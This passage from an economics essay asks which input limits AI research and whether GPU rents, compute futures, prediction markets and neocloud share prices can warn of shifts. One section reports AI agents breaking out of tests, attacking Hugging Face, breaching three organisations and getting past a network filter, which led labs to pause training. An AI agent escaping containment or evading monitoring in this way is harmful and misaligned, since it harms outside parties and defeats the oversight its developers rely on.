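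The paper also derives the same number another way, and the lack of data is most obvious there. If labs minimise costs, the gain per point equals the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, multiplied by roughly 0.15 to 0.3. To reach 15%, a lab would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running them.

No lab publishes that share. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, or about $220,000 a year. An ordinary frontier researcher costs about $1 million a year, and each of Anthropic's researchers directs perhaps $15 million of compute, so agents would account for 1% to 2% of the total. This estimate combines figures from two companies, and a median doesn't reflect the heaviest users. It suggests that the 9% is too high or that the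 factor of 0.15 to 0.3 is too low, because 2% of spending could not produce a gain of that size under the paper's formula.

The same paper lists other gaps in the data. Headcounts do not separate researchers from engineers or salespeople. Estimates of how labs divide their compute do not show what fraction of all research spending goes to experiments. Labs have released very little about what they pay for data. Even a full series for total research spending would be hard to use, because no price index covers a budget in which computation gets cheaper every year and wages do not. Anthropic's prospectus, filed six weeks after the paper's September version, fills some of these gaps, but it combines training, experiments and internal use of Claude on a single line. *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note that two of the paper's authors wrote for METR, a group that measures AI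 capabilities, describes the paper's calibration as "very loose".

Other models rely on assumptions where estimates are missing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out compute for experiments and states that it cannot describe bottlenecks in that compute.

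Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Dividing the gain from each input by its cost would identify the binding input. The answers would not give a good estimate of s, however. With equal weights, doubling compute raises research effort by 33% at s = 0.5, 41% at s = 1 and 46% at s = 2, and managers can't judge a project that finely. Asking about a tenfold increase in compute would separate the cases better, because effort would rise to 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 times its original level.

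Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also argue that controlled experiments are the best way forward. *TasteVal* (2026), an early example that uses AI agents in place of staff, tests how well AI systems choose and run machine-learning experiments. In one condition, the agent, Claude Opus 5.0, had to keep working until it had produced 200,000 tokens of thinking and output or the current experiment had finished. It became 1.38 times as compute-efficient, but the total cost rose by 53%. If matching that gain without the extra thinking would take 1.38 times the compute, then buying more compute would have been cheaper. The extra thinking would be worthwhile only for a lab that could not get more chips at that price. However, the confidence interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

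## Whether the signals can warn of a shift

A lab that orders chips years ahead, or a government that restricts chip exports, needs to know which input will be scarce when its decision takes effect. Signals that identify today's shortage may change too late to inform those decisions.

### What a useful warning needs

How early a warning must come depends on who uses it. A month may be enough for a forecaster. Labs buy most capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a lab that learns of a chip shortage one month early can't add much long-term capacity, though it can postpone experiments or rent short-term chips before its rivals do.

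A good signal also rarely moves when no shift follows. Suppose the scarcest input changes in 10 of 80 quarters, and a signal moves before 8 of those changes. If it also moves in a fifth of the other 70 quarters, it gives 14 false alarms. The signal catches most of the changes, but only 8 of its 22 warnings, or 36%, are right.

A warning should also identify the next scarce input, which is hard to do from a rental price. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, quotes the economist Federico Bandi in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). He argues that the price of compute reflects both the cost of running data centres and the value of the work done in them. A rise can therefore come from a shortage of chips, more expensive electricity or a popular new product.

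### Rents and contracts for later years

Rents for leases of different lengths contain a forecast. Suppose a GPU rents for $2.40 an hour on a one-year lease and $2.20 on a two-year lease. Ignoring interest, the second year then costs

2 × $2.20 − $2.40 = $2.00 an hour

With a 15% cost of capital, the figure is $1.97. Prices are in backwardation when later delivery costs less than delivery now. According to *The Shape of Compute Curve*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, this happens when having the good now is worth a premium. A company such as Meta could save money by waiting for cheaper compute, but might lose more by falling two years behind Google and OpenAI.

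Backwardation, in which long leases rent for less per hour than short ones, is a poor warning that a shortage will ease because it is normal in this market. Chips lose value as better ones arrive, and providers accept less per hour on long leases because banks lend against those leases. A change in the gap between short and long rents is more informative. If one-year rents rise and five-year rents don't, buyers and sellers probably expect the shortage to pass. SemiAnalysis surveys rents for terms from three months to five years but publishes only the one-year H100 series for free, so most outsiders cannot check the gap.

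Other contract terms also depend on what buyers and sellers expect. In early 2026, neoclouds could ask for longer leases and larger prepayments, and choose start and end dates that suited their stock of chips. Some buyers agreed to prepay more than 20% on leases of four years or longer, which had been unusual. Few would accept those terms if they expected chips to be easy to find a year later.

Long-term capacity deals reflect expectations furthest into the future, but large ones are ambiguous. Labs sign them when they expect a shortage, and the chips that suppliers then build can end it. Record commitments could therefore precede either several more years of scarcity or a glut. A lab's use of an exit clause is clearer evidence that scarcity is easing, but it comes only after the lab has found that it doesn't need the chips.

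### Share prices and used chips

The shares of companies that rent out GPUs, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, should reflect many years of expected rents. These companies also have debt, which magnifies changes in the share price. If a company has chips and contracts worth $10 billion and owes $8 billion, its shareholders' stake is worth $2 billion. A drop in expected rents that cut the value of the assets by 5% would then cut the value of the shares by a quarter. The shares can also fall because lenders want more interest, even if expected rents haven't changed.

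Used GPUs carry no such debt. A buyer should pay roughly the value of the rent the chip will still earn, so the resale price depends on how long people expect high rents to last. Suppose the rent rises by $1 an hour on a chip that customers use 90% of the time. At a 15% cost of capital, that adds about $6,900 to the chip's value if the increase lasts one year and about $18,000 if it lasts three.

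Resale prices have not followed rents this closely. Barkr, which publishes an index of used-GPU prices, says that the two markets have largely diverged since the shortage of 2023 and 2024, and that it has not yet seen rents lead resale prices. It considers resale prices the steadier guide to long-term value. Barkr sells its data, which gives it a reason to favor that view, and resale prices could also look steady because few used chips change hands.

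### Compute futures

A futures contract fixes a price now for a later date. When a good can be stored, traders keep its futures price close to today's price, because they can buy the good now, store it and sell it later. Nobody can store a chip-hour, so a compute future would be worth roughly the average forecast of the people trading it, adjusted for the risk they take. Electricity is similar, and it has had a working futures market for decades.

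CME Group (2026), which runs several American futures exchanges, announced compute futures in May 2026 with the index firm Silicon Data. In August, CME Group (2026) set the launch for 5 October, with separate contracts for the H100 and B200 chips. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for an average month, and pays out in cash. If a buyer agrees to $2.75 an hour and the index ends at $3, the buyer receives 730 × $0.25, or $182.50.

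On 3 September, Nodal Exchange and the index firm Compute Desk announced a rival plan, also settled in cash, that covers Hopper and Blackwell chips. Semafor reports that Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, has a third plan with Ornn.

None of these contracts appears to have been trading at the end of October, so there is no record of futures prices to test. The CFTC opened a 60-day consultation on 21 August, and by September CME was not going to have approval in time for its launch date (Campbell, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). By 29 October the regulator had received over 100 responses, and exchanges were still preparing to launch (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

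Even with a record, the prices would be hard to interpret. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, objects to futures on physical GPUs because a new generation arrives every 18 to 24 months, so a chip due for delivery in a year may be outdated by then. Nvidia also sells more than 80% of high-end AI chips, so it largely sets the price. Xing considers futures on GPU time more practical, and the planned contracts take that form.

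Settling futures in cash spares the buyer an outdated chip, but fast chip turnover still affects the price. An H100 future for next year might trade below today's rent because traders expect compute to become plentiful, or only because the H100 will be a year older. Comparing chips does not fully solve this. CME and Silicon Data first announced a standard unit equal to one H100 running for an hour, with fixed coefficients to convert other chips. Between January and October, the H200's rent nearly doubled relative to the H100's, although the two have the same processor, so an H200 coefficient based on January's rents would have been too low by almost half. The final contracts each track a single chip, which avoids this problem.

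Nvidia would also still have market power. It can change rental prices by releasing a chip early, choosing which customers get the first deliveries or buying a neocloud's unsold capacity. A futures price could move on a rumour about any of these even if the scarcest input to research had not changed.

The CFTC worries about manipulation because some indices rely on prices that cloud companies post themselves. A large provider that held futures could earn more on them by changing its price list, or by moving chips on or off a marketplace that the index counts. This would cause false alarms for anyone using the price as a warning.

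### Prediction markets as a substitute

Kalshi, an exchange for bets on yes-or-no questions, already lists contracts on GPU rents. Terry Duffy, CME's chief executive, has asked why his product faces a long review when Kalshi offers a similar one (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

Fortune (2026) describes a bet on whether the average H200 rent in August would exceed $5 an hour. On 6 August, a "yes" cost 30 cents and would pay $1 if correct, so traders put the probability at about 30%. Bets at several price levels give a probability for each price range. If "above $3", "above $4" and "above $6" had cost 98, 75 and 5 cents, the chance of a rent between $4 and $5 would have been 75 − 30, or 45%. Weighting the middle of each range by its probability would have given an expected rent of about $4.58.

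In July Kalshi began publishing forward curves of expected rents for the B200, H200 and A100. Markets Media's *Kalshi Offers Compute Forward Curves* (2026) reports that the curves are based entirely on trading on Kalshi. An algorithm combines weekly and monthly bets into one curve extending up to a year ahead, according to The Next Web's *Kalshi builds a forward curve for computing power*.

These bets attract little trading. Kalshi's total across five chips is $4.4 million, according to figures from the data firm Allium carried by the broker Webull. That would rent about 2,200 H100s for a month at $2.75 an hour. In six completed weekly B200 markets that Allium checked, the median forecast error two days before the result was 10%. Ornn's B200 index, which settles these bets, fell 13% over the four weeks to 17 August, so the typical error was almost as large as that month's movement. Six markets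 are a small sample, but with errors this large the curves could warn only of a very large change.

The best-informed buyers also have little reason to take part. Smalera (2026), in *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI's exposure may be different*, points out that the largest private AI companies left the hourly market for long contracts years ago. The same lack of interest will limit CME's futures, because a lab would need 288,000 contracts to cover 24,000 GPUs for a year, and the index those contracts track may move differently from the lab's own costs.

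### The signals in past shifts

Testing a signal requires dating the shift by other evidence. Delivery times can date the easing after the 2023 shortage. The press reported in February 2024 that, according to UBS analysts, the wait for Nvidia's AI chips had dropped from 8–11 months to 3–4. Revenue is the best independent evidence for the tightening that followed. Anthropic's annualised revenue nearly tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which dates the surge in demand to about January. For the fall in AI shares in October 2026, the question is whether any shift followed.

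| Shift and date | Signal | When it moved | Lead or lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easing, by February 2024 | One-year H100 rent | Fell 21% between the second half of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024 | Unclear, data too coarse |
| | SemiAnalysis composite of rental prices | Fell 28% over the same interval | Unclear, data too coarse |
| | Neocloud shares | CoreWeave and Nebius not yet trading | No test |
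| Tightening, about January 2026 | Memory prices | Rose steeply through the second half of 2025 | Led by several months |
| | One-year H100 rent | Lowest in October 2025, above $2 by late January | Same month |
| | On-demand occupancy | Full by February | Lagged by up to a month |
| | SemiAnalysis composite | Flat to March | Missed it |
| | Ornn's spot index | Fell in early 2026; B200 rose from March | Lagged by about two months |
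| | Nebius's posted H100 price | Rose in May | Lagged by four months |
| | Neocloud shares | Near the low end of their range in spring 2026 | Wrong direction |
| No shift in compute by late November 2026 | Neocloud and Nvidia shares | Fell in October | False alarm so far |

No measure of GPU rents clearly led either of the first two shifts. The one-year contract rent did best in 2026, but it moved with the shift, not before it. Comparing the rent with its earlier decline might have given an earlier warning. The rent fell about 15% over the year to October 2025, and at that pace it would have been about $1.63 in January instead of $1.78. A careful observer could have noticed this 9% gap, but the survey's middle range that month ran from $1.50 to $2.05, so the gap could easily have been noise.

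Memory prices are the only signal in the table that moved early, and memory was probably the scarcest component in 2026. Higher memory prices may also have helped cause the squeeze by making new clusters more expensive. But one success is weak evidence that memory prices can warn of a shift. DRAM prices also rose steeply in 2017, when AI labs used a small fraction of the world's chips, and no compute shortage followed.

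Occupancy may have risen earlier than the table shows. SemiAnalysis reports that renters took most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February. Without published monthly figures for late 2025, nobody outside the providers can tell whether occupancy was already climbing in the autumn.

Tunguz offers model releases as an earlier trigger, observing that every major release since September 2025 preceded or coincided with a jump in B200 prices. The link is plausible, since a new model brings in users and may need the larger memory of a newer chip. But the pattern would be easy to find by chance. If labs release a major model every three weeks, and any price jump in the two weeks after a release counts as a match, two-thirds of jumps at random dates would match.

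### Why most forecasts of rents failed

Before late 2025, most observers expected H100 rents to fall steeply as Blackwell chips arrived. Financial analysts criticised cloud companies that spread the cost of a GPU over six years, because they thought the chips would lose their value sooner. Blackwell chips did make computation cheaper, as expected, and if demand had stayed constant, the older chips would have become nearly worthless.

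Demand grew as coding agents and video generation became products that people would pay for. SemiAnalysis estimates that these products return five to ten times what users spend on them. At that return, customers keep buying even when the price of compute doubles. The forecasters had extrapolated a cost trend, which is slow and easy to measure. They could not foresee a change in demand that depended on how well the next few models worked.

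Investors were slow to respond to the shortage of clusters. In spring 2026, customers struggled to find any, yet shares of CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN were at the low end of their range for the previous 6 to 12 months. SemiAnalysis attributed the low share prices to investors' belief that a glut was coming. Its own forecast, that rents were more likely to rise than fall, was right for the H100 until late May and for Blackwell chips until late October. Its survey was better evidence than share prices.

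SemiAnalysis named three things to watch for a turn: how far new Blackwell clusters relieve the shortage, whether chip and memory supply gets worse, and how fast the labs' revenue grows. These are mostly quantities, which may be more useful than rents because they change before rents have to. The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether revenue growth changes first. H100 rents stopped rising in late May, before the quarter in which Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% to 47%, so for that chip, rents changed before revenue growth did.

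### Shares against rents in October 2026

AI shares and chip rents diverged again in October. Shares fell sharply for two weeks, with CoreWeave and Nebius among the hardest hit, and Nvidia was down 7.6% for the month when Asianet Newsable reported on the fall. But the B200 rented for 120% more than in January, and even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Use of AI models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had also jumped.

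If shares lead rents, rents should have dropped soon afterwards. The B300 rent did fall 7% between the end of October and late November. But limits on renting chips to Chinese companies explain at least part of that fall, and investors in October were worried instead that enormous spending on data centres would not pay off and that neoclouds could not carry their debts.

The fall in shares may therefore have been a warning about financing rather than chips. Lenders were pulling back from neoclouds, which delays new clusters and at first pushes rents up, so it would have been wrong to read the fall as a sign of plentiful compute. Rents and shares could then diverge for months, with traders in both markets right about what they were pricing.

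The spring case is harder to excuse this way, because financing had not yet dried up and providers could demand better terms from every customer, yet share prices were still low. Share prices have now twice failed to predict the near future of compute, but two cases over eight months are too few to rule out that investors will be right about later years.

### A limit without a price

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some training even though they had the chips, staff, data and money for it. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. Its September post *Path to Astra* says its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*,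 reports that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September. The company stopped a training run after an agent in it got past a network filter, according to the Press Trust of India. It also said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools until it was confident in additional safeguards.

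OpenAI and Anthropic lacked confidence that they could contain and monitor their models, and they could not rent that confidence as they rent GPUs. Until the safeguards are ready, one more GPU adds nothing to the progress of a paused run, however many customers would pay for the same GPU. The shadow price of compute in that run therefore drops to zero, while the market rent stays where it was.

Market data showed no clear sign of the pauses. The index of completed H100 rentals rose 4.6% in the 30 days to mid-October, which include the weeks after the September pause. Ornn's B200 index fell 13% between 20 July and 17 August, around the time of the first pause, but Dune, a data firm, notes that it was coming down from a high in late July and that the H200 ended the same period where it had started. OpenAI also rents most of its chips on long contracts and could use them for other research or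 to serve customers, so a pause of a few weeks would put few of them on the spot market. Its accounts would show no change either, since it pays its suppliers whether or not a run goes ahead.

Public reports of incidents gave some notice. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, about a month before OpenAI announced its first pause. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests, about a month before its own announcement. In September, however, the public learned of the filter incident and the pause together. Incident reports also come late. Anthropic's July disclosure covered breaches dating back to April. How often a lab's monitoring catches agents outside their permitted scope would be a better predictor of such limits, but the labs do not publish this regularly.

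### A method that makes idle chips valuable

Suppose labs run out of good ideas after a few years of building data centres. Chips sit idle or run experiments that yield little useful information, chip rental prices drop towards running costs, and researchers who can find better uses for the chips are the scarce input. If one lab then discovers a training method that turns extra compute into much more capable models, compute becomes the scarce input within days.

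That lab would first cancel low-value experiments and move chips to the new method, possibly taking some from customers. Outsiders can't see these changes. Next it would rent whatever it could get quickly, so on-demand occupancy would rise before prices did. During mining on Vast.ai, occupancy climbed for about two months before prices moved. One-year rents would rise next, then posted prices. After that, once the lab was sure that the method worked at scale, it would order memory and long-term capacity. Share prices could jump whenever the news leaked.

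In a sold-out market like that of early 2026, the price would move at once.

Rents cannot rise ahead of the discovery, because traders don't know when it will come. Suppose the rent is $2, and everyone agrees on a 5% chance that a discovery within the year will double it. A one-year future would trade at about 0.95 × $2 + 0.05 × $4, or $2.10. It would still trade at about $2.10 on the day before the discovery, because traders could not tell that day from any other.

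The discoverer also has a reason to keep quiet, because announcing the method would raise the price of the chips it needs. An unusually large chip purchase by one lab might be the only advance sign, and it would look the same as a purchase made to serve more customers.

An earlier discovery was slower to affect rents. OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, in September 2024. Rivals soon copied the approach, yet one-year H100 rents fell for another 13 months. The method began with small runs, and it took time to turn into products that used a lot of compute, above all coding agents. An observer who learns of a method only when it is published may therefore still have a year before it affects the market. A method that needed huge runs from the start would leave much less time.

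### Agents that make research labour plentiful

AI agents that can do most of a researcher's work would also change which input is scarcest, but gradually. The formula from the first section gives an idea of how much. In this example, compute and research labour start with equal weights and quantities, then agents raise labour tenfold while compute for experiments stays the same.

| | s = 0.5 | s = 2 |
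|---|---|---|
| Value of one more unit of compute | 3.3 times as high | 2.1 times as high |
| Value of one more unit of research labour | Down 97% | Down 34% |

Compute becomes more valuable in both cases. The value of labour depends much more on s, so pay would be a better indicator than rents of how well agents replace people.

Spending inside the labs would change first. OpenAI has already reported that the share of research compute going to coding agents rose 100-fold in six months, so this signal may already be changing. The rise could also mean only that researchers use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. Openings for junior research engineers would fall next, since a lab can stop hiring within a month. Junior pay would respond later, because employees hold share awards that last for years.

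GPU rents would probably rise over the same period, but they would also rise if labs had more customers. Rising rents and falling junior pay together would be much harder to explain by customer demand alone, because labs with more customers usually want more engineers. But no lab has published pay by seniority from before the agents arrived, so the baseline may already be lost.
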